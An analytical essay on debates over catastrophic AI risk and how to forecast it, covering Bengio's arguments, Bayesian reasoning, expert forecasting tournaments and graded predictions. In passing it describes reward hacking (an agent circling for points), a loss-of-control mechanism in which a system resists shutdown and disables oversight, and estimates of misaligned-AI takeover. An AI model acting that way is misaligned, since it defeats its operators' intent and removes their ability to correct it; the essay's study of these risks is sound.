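In his mid-2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio answered the most common reasons for dismissing catastrophic risk. He argues that people should have very strong evidence before they conclude that there is nothing to worry about, because the case for danger is plausible and the stakes are very high.

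High stakes are a reason to recheck a belief, but they are not evidence against it. Hansson illustrates this with a revolver. If he had opened it and found it empty, he would say that he knows it is unloaded, yet he could reasonably refuse to let someone point it at his head and pull the trigger. The comparison with AI is limited, because everyone agrees that a loaded revolver can kill, while critics of AI warnings dispute whether a superintelligent system would be dangerous at all.

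Several of Bengio's replies depend on AI continuing to improve. Some people say that AI will never equal human intelligence because it lacks consciousness or only predicts the next word. He answers that the danger depends on what a system can do, regardless of how it does it, and that AI's abilities have grown for decades. Others accept that AI may equal people but doubt that it will far surpass them. Bengio replies that AI only needs to match the best AI researchers. Developers could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of one trained model, which together might produce superintelligence within months. Still others expect a superintelligence to be kind. He responds that deals work only when neither side is confident of defeating the other. A system that had the goal of preserving itself and could easily overpower humanity might have no reason to bargain.

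If AI had stopped improving in 2024, all of these replies would concern machines that nobody knew how to build. At the time, Bengio conceded that chatbots reasoned and planned less well than people. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues were reporting that AI systems had achieved gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. AI agents could also reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from tasks that take less than ten minutes a year earlier. This progress makes the arrival of superhuman AI more plausible, but it provides little evidence about whether such a system would turn against people.

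His other replies would still hold if AI progress slowed. The most important is that laws, regulators and treaties take years or even decades to set up, and nobody knows when AI will reach human level. Bengio admits that progress could stall for decades, but he recalls that most AI researchers, including him, had expected ChatGPT's abilities to be decades away. To rebut this reply, a critic would have to show that institutions have enough time to prepare before the danger arrives.

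His answer to the claim that companies will build only well-behaved AI doesn't depend on faster progress either. He points out that fossil fuel companies and the makers of the drug thalidomide had commercial reasons to run risks that fell on other people. Developers also face a technical problem, because they give a system a goal and only an approximate description of what it must not do. When the goal is hard to reach within those limits, a system that searches hard enough is likely to find a way to follow the rules as written while defeating their purpose. Existing systems already do this on a small scale. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank, describes an AI agent that learned to go in circles collecting points instead of finishing a computer race.

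People who work on present harms have asked Bengio to stop talking about catastrophe, arguing that it draws attention away from human rights violations. He replies that nobody tells climate campaigners to keep quiet for the sake of children in forced labour, and that people worried about present harms and people worried about catastrophe both want public oversight of AI. He would understand the request if the people making it had a strong argument that a catastrophe is impossible. The Brookings commentary differs from Bengio on priorities and says policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent harms, but it also calls it "crucial" for policymakers to understand the existential threat.

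The commentary also shows how much a judgement about priorities can depend on a forecast. In July 2025, it found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of a human technician. Seven months later, Bengio and colleagues cited a test of research engineering in which AI agents beat people at two-hour tasks but did worse at eight-hour ones.

Another objection compares the argument to Pascal's wager, which holds that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of hell outweighs everything else. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, then by the same reasoning people should act on any story about it, however unlikely. Bengio answers that the probability is not tiny. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm from AI at 5%. He adds that AI could cause many finite disasters bad enough to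 justify attention.

Bengio's reply to the comparison with Pascal relies on the survey's 5% figure rather than on AI progress. Critics object that nobody can reliably calculate such figures, and Bengio agrees that no quantitative model exists. He trusts the 5% "to some extent", much as he trusts economists' long-term predictions, but says it should not drive policy alone. Anyone who thinks the researchers were guessing will not accept that the figure refutes the comparison. To persuade them, Bengio has to rely on his account of how AI could acquire dangerous goals, most simply because a person gives it some.

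### What the absence of a catastrophe proves

El Louadi argued that decades without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows by how much. The probabilities in this example are invented.

Suppose that someone initially gives a 10% probability to the "dangerous hypothesis" that AI development is heading for a catastrophe. Even if the hypothesis is true, the catastrophe would probably not have happened yet, because existing systems are too weak. Let the chance of no catastrophe by now be 95% if the hypothesis is true and 100% if it is false. Bayes' rule then gives:

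(0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.095 ÷ 0.995 ≈ 9.5%

If 100 of 1,000 possible worlds are dangerous, and a catastrophe has already struck five of those, then 95 of the 995 remaining worlds are dangerous. People in one of those 995 worlds have learned almost nothing from having survived about whether their world is dangerous.

The result changes if a dangerous technology would probably have produced warning signs by now. Suppose the chance of seeing no signs is only 30% if the hypothesis is true, and again 100% if it is false. Only 30 of the 100 dangerous worlds would then show no signs, along with all 900 safe ones, so the probability that the hypothesis is true would fall to 30 ÷ 930, or about 3.2%. It would fall below 1% only if the chance of seeing no signs in a dangerous world were about 9% or less.

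A sceptic who cites the absence of warning signs as evidence against future catastrophic AI harm needs to explain which signs a dangerous technology would have produced by 2026, and why.

She also has to accept a higher probability of danger if the signs do appear. Suppose that 70% of the dangerous worlds show signs, and that 20% of the safe ones do too, since safe technologies sometimes cause alarming incidents. Seeing no signs would lower the probability of danger from 10% to 4%, while seeing them would raise it to 28%. Her estimate therefore depends heavily on whether events such as the 2026 intrusions by AI agents count as signs, and on how often similar events would happen if AI were safe.

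The calculation does not determine the starting probability. Someone who starts at 1% and applies the 95% figure ends at about 0.95%, which is as consistent as going from 10% to 9.5%. Defenders can use the example to show that the absence of catastrophe is weak evidence of safety, but not that the danger is large.

### Which dangers to leave out

The case for early reporting justifies describing a possible danger but doesn't establish how probable it is. A risk report could explain how a loss of control might happen and list the evidence without estimating its probability. Hansson thinks a rough judgement such as "It is possible that this may happen" often serves people with limited time and knowledge better than a number.

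But a report that listed every conceivable disaster would be useless. *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic* argues that far-fetched scenarios can do harm by taking attention away from urgent problems, such as patient care in medicine. Defenders of early reporting therefore need a rule for excluding fanciful dangers.

UK officials generally include a danger in their risk assessments if evidence suggests at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of its happening in the next year, according to an internal description of their method that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published. For deliberate attacks, they can instead rely on credible evidence that somebody has the intent and the capability, and that the country is vulnerable.

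The numerical limit does not suit AI catastrophe well. It requires a probability, which critics say nobody can supply, and it does not account for the severity of the harm. A 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to an average of 80,000 deaths a year, so even a danger slightly below the limit could matter a great deal. The test for attacks is easier to adapt. One can ask whether an AI system tends to act against instructions, whether it is able to cause the harm, and whether people could stop it. METR asked similar questions when it assessed the means, motive and opportunity of AI agents inside companies.

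Another approach, proposed by Hansson (2011) in *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies*, is to test arguments that rest on a mere possibility. The first step is to look for similar arguments that point the other way. Someone who says that an advanced AI system might destroy humanity must also consider that it might prevent a different disaster. Scientists then try to make each argument more specific or refute it. The arguments that survive count as more serious if the danger is new, has no limits in space or time, or interferes with complex systems. An uncontrollable superintelligence would score highly on all three criteria, but they apply only if the argument for it survives scientific scrutiny.

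A simpler rule for AI risk reports could draw on three kinds of support. The first is a mechanism, which is a step-by-step account of how the harm would come about. The second is an intermediate step that researchers could observe before the harm occurs. If they looked for it and did not find it, that would count against the danger. The third is a trend in capability that shows systems are getting closer to the abilities needed to cause the harm.

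Someone could warn that an AI system might broadcast a signal that brings hostile aliens to Earth. The warning includes a mechanism of sorts, but there is no sign of the aliens or any trend towards their arrival, so a report can leave it out. The case for reporting loss of control is much stronger. The proposed mechanism is that a system pursues a goal, finds that avoiding shutdown helps, and becomes able to resist the people who want to stop it. Researchers can test whether models disable oversight to reach a goal, and AI agents are handling longer and longer tasks alone.

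A reasonable rule would always require a mechanism, together with either a checkable step or a trend. Requiring all three would be too strict. A nationwide blackout has a clear mechanism, and outages abroad have shown parts of it at work, but no growing capability leads towards it. A trend without a mechanism should not be enough either. In 1960, someone who extended the past thirty years of aircraft speeds would have expected passengers to fly far faster than they do today.

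Even this rule would let in some dangers that turn out to be imaginary, because an author can easily invent a mechanism and may choose an intermediate step that is bound to occur. A report should therefore say which steps have support, which have none, and what finding would lead its authors to drop the entry. When UK officials lack the evidence to assess a danger, they put it "under review" and come back to it later.

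## Whether an unprecedented event can be given a probability

A mechanism, a checkable step or a trend can justify an entry in a risk report, but none of them establishes the danger's probability. Forecasters have still given probabilities for something that has never happened. Hubinger's figure is more than 10% within a decade, and the median in the December 2023 survey was 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept that unique events can have probabilities. They object that the existing forecasts lack the justification a government owes people when it restricts what they may do, for example by stopping companies from releasing models that anyone can download.

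A forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic of a probability can count similar past cases, deduce the probability from a theory, or ask the sceptic to trust her judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three approaches fail for human extinction caused by AI.

### Past cases and theories

An insurer estimates how likely a driver is to crash from how often similar drivers have crashed. Those drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster uses to estimate how often something will happen. Someone always has to choose the class. The choice matters little for car insurance, where Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that estimates might vary by 20% depending on the data, but it matters more in politics. As of 2015, no country had ever left the euro, but Philip Tetlock, who studied forecasters for 20 years, pointed out that one could still treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation,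 a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, all of which have happened before.

People have proposed estimating the probability of extinction through AI by comparison with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these helps with the main unknowns, whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. They admit that the difference from the Greek case is one of degree, but it is a large one. A forecaster can also get either an alarming or a reassuring number from animal extinctions by choosing how to count, because almost every species that has ever lived is extinct, but very few die out in any one century.

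A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. They can extend that relationship to impacts larger than any observed. Data from nuclear weapons tests, along with some physics, give the energy needed to raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Combining the two results gives a probability for a disaster with no precedent in human history.

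There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have tried to predict when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as many computations as a human brain and guessing how many a brain performs. Narayanan and Kapoor consider those assumptions far weaker than the ones behind the asteroid estimate. Even if the assumptions were correct, they would only give a date for the necessary computing power, and a forecaster would still have to guess whether anyone could control the resulting AI.

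A forecaster who uses a theory must also allow for the chance that it is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who writes that this possibility often dominates estimates of very unlikely and very harmful events. For example, suppose a model puts a danger at one in a million. The forecaster thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case she would put the danger at 1%. Her overall estimate is then about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the model's figure, and almost all of it comes from her guess about the model's errors. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that anyone who follows Bostrom's advice on AI is bound to end up with a guess. The same applies to anyone who puts the danger close to zero.

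### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Without past cases or a theory, forecasters can only report subjective probabilities, numbers that express how strongly they believe something. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament the most elaborate attempt to collect such numbers for human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other dangers, and the rest were superforecasters, whose good records come from short-term predictions.

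Forecasting tournaments normally pay people for accurate forecasts, but nobody could be paid for correctly forecasting extinction, and few participants wanted to wait until 2100 for the other answers. Three months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback is slow and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. The organisers therefore paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and also accurately predicted what the other participants would forecast. The second method, called reciprocal scoring, had worked about as well as normal scoring in some practical tests, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies.

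The AI specialists gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. A quarter of them gave 0.25% or less, and a quarter gave 12% or more. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, which The Irish Times quoted against the more alarming forecasts. Three quarters of them gave 1% or less, and the lowest quarter gave estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor could not distinguish from zero on the published graph. Narayanan and Kapoor calculated that the estimates of the 75th-percentile specialist and the 25th-percentile superforecaster differed by a factor of at least 100.

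The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds over four months of discussion, even among the most active participants and with money on offer for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence like ideal statisticians. It is less puzzling if people look for support for what they already believe when nobody will soon prove them wrong. Two results fit this second explanation. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

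Participants who gave high probabilities for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons. These dangers have little in common technically, so general outlook probably explains some of the disagreement about AI. Recruitment may explain some of it too. People commenting on the institute's announcement pointed out that about 42% of the specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, part of which prioritizes existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas.

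The wording of a question can matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages made estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower. One of the institute's employees replied, in a personal capacity, that the effect was probably smaller among specialists with settled views and superforecasters used to probabilities. That sounds right, but even a much smaller effect would be large. If switching to odds divided the specialists' 3% by only 100, it would fall to 0.03%, well below the superforecasters' 0.38%.

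Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters over the specialists if they had to trust anyone, because earlier research found trained forecasters more accurate. In this tournament, however, the two groups performed about equally well overall on the 38 short-run questions settled by mid-2025. Skilled forecasters also disagree with one another. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* cites 13 members of Samotsvety, another forecasting group, who gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100. An estimate for takeover should be somewhat higher than one for extinction, because people could survive a takeover, but 25% is more than 60 times the superforecasters' median for extinction.

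### A newer panel with higher numbers

The largest recent collection of such judgements is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026), a study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

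Each expert rated the risks they knew about from a list of 24. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies would add no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

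The panel's average probability of a catastrophic outcome without new measures was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for AI systems that acquire dangerous capabilities, at 21.5%, followed by AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0% and the concentration of power at 18.0%. With pragmatic measures, the first two fell to about 12%, and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the tournament's because the two groups were answering different questions. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy. A loss of $100 billion is about $12.50 for each person alive. In the tournament, a catastrophe had to kill around 800 million people, and the tournament groups' estimates for one caused by AI by 2030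 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* reported the panel's highest figure as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions". But an expert who expected an expensive wave of cyberattacks and no deaths would also have contributed to that figure.

| Who gave the estimate | What it refers to | Estimate |
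|---|---|---|
| AI specialists in the 2022 tournament | Human extinction through AI by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Human extinction through AI by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| 13 Samotsvety forecasters | Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 | 25% |
| Saeri and colleagues' panel | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or similar, from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |

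Saeri and colleagues publish a margin of error with each average, which for dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. This range describes how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, and it would be just as narrow if all the experts made the same mistake. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as summaries of belief, not as frequencies checked against events. Their experts know about AI risks but have no record as forecasters. Some volunteered for the study, and volunteers may be more worried about AI risks than their colleagues.

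Readers also cannot combine the 18 risks into one total. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. But many of them overlap, since the same AI-designed weapon could count under two headings, and Saeri and colleagues never asked for the combined probability. When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* summarised the study online, a reader named Vasco Grilo asked how different the answers would have been if the question had covered every cause instead of only AI. He suggested that if the answers would have been similar, respondents may be blaming AI for dangers that already existed.

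A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that astronomers can calculate the danger from an asteroid without considering what people would do about it, whereas AI exists only because of what people do. A bare probability of an AI catastrophe doesn't show whether the forecaster expects governments to intervene, so two people who agree about the technology can give very different numbers because one of them trusts regulators more. The study by Saeri and colleagues handles this problem better than most forecasts of extinction because it asks the question under two scenarios. However, the descriptions of the scenarios are short, and the researchers admit that the experts may have imagined different policies.

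### How to score a forecaster

Someone who cannot explain a forecast may still deserve trust if her earlier forecasts were good. Those forecasts can be judged with scoring rules, which are formulas that grade a probability once the outcome is known.

The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.3² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. For the same forecast, it is ln 0.7, or about −0.36, if it rains and ln 0.3, or about −1.20, if it does not. Under both rules, a score closer to zero is better, and a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the probability she believes.

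The Brier and logarithmic scores treat rare events differently. If two forecasters give an event chances of 1% and 0.01% and it does not happen, both get nearly perfect Brier scores. The logarithmic score separates them a little more. It also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then occurs, which no later success can offset.

Narayanan and Kapoor think this penalty encourages unsure forecasters to report the high end of their range. Suppose a forecaster finds three values for the chance of a disaster equally plausible: one in a million, 1 in 10,000, and 3%. Her median is 1 in 10,000, but the scoring rule rewards her for reporting the mean, which is about 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest the median may be closer to what people intuitively mean by her true belief. For planning, however, the mean is the right number. If 100 worlds matched each of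 her three values, about three of the 300 would suffer the disaster, or 1%. Nearly all of that risk comes from the 3% estimate, which the mean alone doesn't show.

### Two forecasters, F and G

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that no track record can reveal whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. In their thought experiment, the true probabilities of a large number of events are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecaster F knows each probability and reports it. Forecaster G knows them too but never goes below 1%, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance. F is the better forecaster by construction. They find that each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score, so by this calculation alone nobody could ever tell F from G.

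But in their set-up F and G forecast two different sets of events, so most of the difference between their scores may come from the events themselves, as it might with two students who sat different exams. If F and G forecast the same events, they give identical answers whenever the true probability is 1% or more, which is 99% of the time. Luck on those events affects both scores equally, so only the events below 1% can make their scores differ.

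The following calculation is this reference's own. Let e be G's floor of 0.01, and let p be the true probability of an event. When p is below e, F's lead over G in the logarithmic score changes as follows:

- If the event happens, it changes by ln(p/e), which is negative, so F loses ground.
- If the event does not happen, it changes by about e − p, a small gain for F.

Averaging over both outcomes, and over all values of p from 0 to 1, gives F's expected gain per question and the variance of that gain:

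mean ≈ ∫₀ᵉ [p ln(p/e) + e − p] dp = −e²/4 + e²/2 = e²/4

variance ≈ ∫₀ᵉ p [ln(p/e)]² dp = e²/4

After N questions, F's expected lead is N × e²/4, and its standard deviation is the square root of the same quantity. For F to be ahead with 95% probability, the expected lead must be 1.645 standard deviations above zero:

N = 1.645² × (e²/4) ÷ (e²/4)² = 1.645² × 4/e² ≈ 108,000

About 110,000 shared questions are enough, instead of a hundred million. If the organisers ask only about events with a true probability below 1%, every question counts and about 1,100 are enough.

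The formula assumes that F's lead follows a bell curve. In fact F gains slowly and loses ground in occasional jumps, since only about five of those 1,100 events would happen. Allowing for this raises the totals to about 140,000 and 1,400. With the Brier score, F's mean gain is e³/3 and its variance is about e⁴/3, which gives about 81,000 shared questions in place of a trillion. (On separate questions, Narayanan and Kapoor's totals are actually too low, because they leave out constant factors. Restoring these gives about two billion for the logarithmic score and two trillion for the Brier score.)

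Collecting 1,100 suitable questions would be possible but hard, partly because nobody knows in advance which events have a true probability below 1%. Gross exaggeration can be detected with fewer. Suppose a forecaster gives 300 independent events a 1% chance each when the true chance of each is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, although her forecasts implied only a 5% chance of that.

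Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong to call the overestimation of rare dangers "simply empirically undetectable", but their more basic objection still holds. If somebody who is good at predicting elections announces that aliens will land within a year, her record is no reason to believe her. A forecaster might be excellent on plane crashes, bank failures and dam collapses and know nothing useful about superintelligence. Testing her on 1,100 rare events can show that she does not exaggerate rare dangers in general, which rules out one common reason for distrusting her, but not that her skill extends to a kind of event that has never happened and would leave nobody to score the forecast.

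### In defence of the numbers

Molly Hickman, one of Karger's co-authors, later moved to the forecasting website Metaculus and wrote a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. She argues that everyone makes claims about the future, including people who call a danger "negligible", and that readers interpret such words very differently. With numbers, she argues, two people can at least see where they disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor counter that readers interpret numbers very differently too. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the probability of doom at only 15%, about a thousand times what Narayanan and Kapoor would consider optimistic.

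Hickman also values the way forecasts change over time. On 15 December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The figure rose to 45% by late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were still printing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good record, but events settled the question within weeks, and forecasters could see troops at the border and compare earlier invasions. Events can't correct forecasts of human extinction in the same way. Her comparison with nuclear escalation is closer to the extinction case, because nuclear weapons have been used in only one war and governments still have to judge whether a particular step would make their use more likely.

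Hickman uses an imagined case to show how two people can learn from each other's numbers. One puts existential risk from AI at one in a million, and the other puts it at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand. The second had expected the attack and raises theirs only to 10.2%.

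The first person's numbers contradict each other. A 1% chance of an event that would raise the danger to 1 in 1,000 implies a danger of at least 1 in 100,000, which is ten times what this person claimed to believe. The mistake helps her argument more than it hurts it, because nobody could have found the contradiction if the person had only called the danger "negligible" and the attack "unlikely".

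Breaking a forecast into steps exposes more contradictions of this kind. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a method in which experts draw up a simplified network of questions about nearer events, choosing those most informative about the distant one. The method can show where forecasters disagree, but it does not make the final number reliable. If a catastrophe requires five steps and a forecaster gives each a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the total is about 3%. A forecaster who gives each step 80% gets about 33%, so a moderate difference at every step produces a roughly tenfold difference in the total.

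### Who has to justify a number

Several readers told Narayanan and Kapoor that if nobody can estimate the danger, nobody can be confident that it is small. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor make their own claim about probabilities at the end of their essay, where they assert that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk.

They answer part of this in a footnote, arguing that people who cite high estimates of the danger to justify government restrictions on freedom must defend those estimates, including against the suspicion that they are inflated. Low estimates would deserve the same scrutiny if someone used them to demand restrictions. They give this as their reason for setting aside arguments that forecasters might underestimate the risk, though they also say they find those arguments less persuasive.

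This is a reasonable principle for a government that is about to restrict something, and the consequences of acting early or late are a separate matter. But the burden of proof only determines who has to produce evidence, not how large the danger is, and Narayanan and Kapoor still have to defend their own claim that restrictions would backfire. The principle also has less force against a risk report, which restricts nobody. Narayanan and Kapoor ask only that published forecasts clearly explain their method and evidence, and they praise the tournament for doing so. They want policymakers to ignore surveys that only add up researchers' opinions. The study by Saeri and colleagues falls between the tournament and such surveys, since they published their data and the experts' reasons but had no way to check the experts' accuracy.

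### A probability and the confidence behind it

Separating a probability from the confidence it deserves makes much of this dispute easier to follow. Narayanan and Kapoor take the distinction from Friedman and Zeckhauser, who showed that two forecasts with the same probability can call for different decisions. A coin that has landed heads in about half of 10,000 throws has a 50% chance of heads on the next one. Someone who knows nothing about two boxers may also give each a 50% chance of winning, but she should be much less confident in that number, because looking at the boxers' records could change it.

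Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI forecasts do badly on two of Friedman and Zeckhauser's three measures of confidence, because the forecasts have no sound basis in evidence and reasonable people's estimates vary widely. The tournament supports both claims. A forecaster can accept them and still have a best estimate, just as she can for the boxers. That estimate is all she needs if she has to make a single bet that she can never revise. Confidence matters when she can wait, gather information or choose something reversible, because a poorly supported estimate is more likely to change.

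A risk report can give both an estimate and the level of confidence in it. UK officials already attach a confidence rating to each score in their national assessment, and Anthropic rates the danger from novel chemical and biological weapons as "low" with substantial uncertainty. An entry on extinction through AI could give the tournament's two medians, 3% and 0.38%, along with the spread within each group, the date of the forecasts, and a note that the groups still disagreed after four months of argument. Without these details, a reader might take 3% for the same kind of number as an astronomer's estimate of the chance of an asteroid impact.

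## How earlier forecasts and warnings turned out

Nobody can yet score the tournament's estimates of extinction by 2100, but events have settled some of its shorter-term questions. Some of the dates other forecasters gave for AI progress have also passed. Most of these settled forecasts concern test scores, dates or revenue, and very few concern harm, but they show whether forecasters have tended to expect too much or too little of AI. Warnings about food, chemicals and disease go back much further, so researchers have been able to ask how many proved false.

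### Forecasts that were too low

Events had settled 38 of the 172 questions by mid-2025, including four about well-known AI tests. Participants had underestimated AI on all four, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results that AI systems later achieved.

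| What AI systems achieved | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Their score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Their score on the MMLU exam | 25% | 7.2% |
| Their score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists did better on all four. Their figure for each result was between 2 and 4 times the superforecasters', and the four ratios multiply to about 65. If the results were independent, someone who trusted both groups equally in 2022 should now favour the specialists' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But a single cause, faster improvement in language models than expected, could explain all four results, in which case the ratio should be nearer 3 to 1.

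The specialists also gave the higher estimate of extinction, 3% against 0.38%. But the institute found that participants who scored well on the short-run questions were neither more nor less worried about the long run than those who scored badly. Those questions covered subjects from bioweapons to renewable energy, so the comparison doesn't show whether the people who foresaw AI's progress in particular are more worried.

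In climate technology, the specialists' forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. The specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The specialists expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. In both AI and climate technology, the specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters did. The AI specialists' better forecasts may come from knowing more about AI, or from a habit of expecting fast progress in one's own field, which turned out to be right for AI but not for hydrogen.

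The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical forecaster in either group failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. The institute explains that many questions were about improbable events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Always predicting no change would be useless in a risk report, because it would miss the start of every pandemic despite being right in almost every year.

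The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. That is a reason to give a group's median more weight than one person's estimate, such as Hubinger's 10%, although the institute could confirm this advantage only on short-run questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's later panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and others also underestimated AI progress. In its survey from November and December 2025, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

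A reader of the survey pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so this apparent five years of progress in a few weeks rests on a handful of solutions. GPT-5.2 had solved five of the problems, while the panel's forecast of 14% meant about two. Earlier models had already solved three between them, though no single model had solved more than one. A difference of three problems is little evidence for judging anyone, though the panel was still wrong in the same direction as the tournament's participants.

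A survey of 421 people at the start of 2025 produced much better forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best AI result was 40.7%. The median forecast was also almost exactly right for a test of machine-learning research. It was too low for a set of hacking challenges (62%, against an actual 82%) and too high for a test of fixing real software (88%, against an actual 80.9%).

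Three quarters of these people thought there was at least a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. Most found the survey through a newsletter and posts about AI, so they do not represent AI researchers in general. Their results count against the idea that people who fear catastrophe must be poor judges of what AI can do.

Survey respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the year's test scores about as well as those who expected it later, so the survey did not settle when it will arrive. Epoch AI suggests that this is because two people may agree about test scores but disagree about what they mean. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expects human-level AI fairly soon, while Ege Erdil, one of the critics who call stories of doom unfalsifiable, has argued that it is decades away. Erdil may expect scores to rise as fast as Lifland does but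 consider them weaker evidence of progress towards human-level AI.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project included many dated predictions in *AI 2027* so that they could check them. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the speed of real progress with the speed in the scenario. A score of 100% means events are on schedule. At 65%, progress that takes a year in the scenario takes about 18 months in reality.

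The project's first result, in February 2026, was roughly 65%. The scenario predicted that AI systems would reach 85% on the software-fixing test by mid-2025, up from 72%, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation in October, four months later than predicted, but its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

The result depends on how one combines the predictions. The 15 individual values have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project preferred to average by category, because seven of the 15 concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. This gave 58–66%, which was less favorable to the project. Predictions in words were harder to grade strictly. The project judged most of these to be on schedule, but a reader objected that one, that companies would update their models "frequently", never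 specified how often.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to roughly 70–90%. Part of the increase may come from dropping older predictions from the comparison, including inaccurate ones about mid-2025 test scores. The project also admitted some clear errors in its scenario. The Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and leading American companies were less secure than the scenario assumed. The prediction that Chinese models would be about six months behind was close to the measured gap of seven months.

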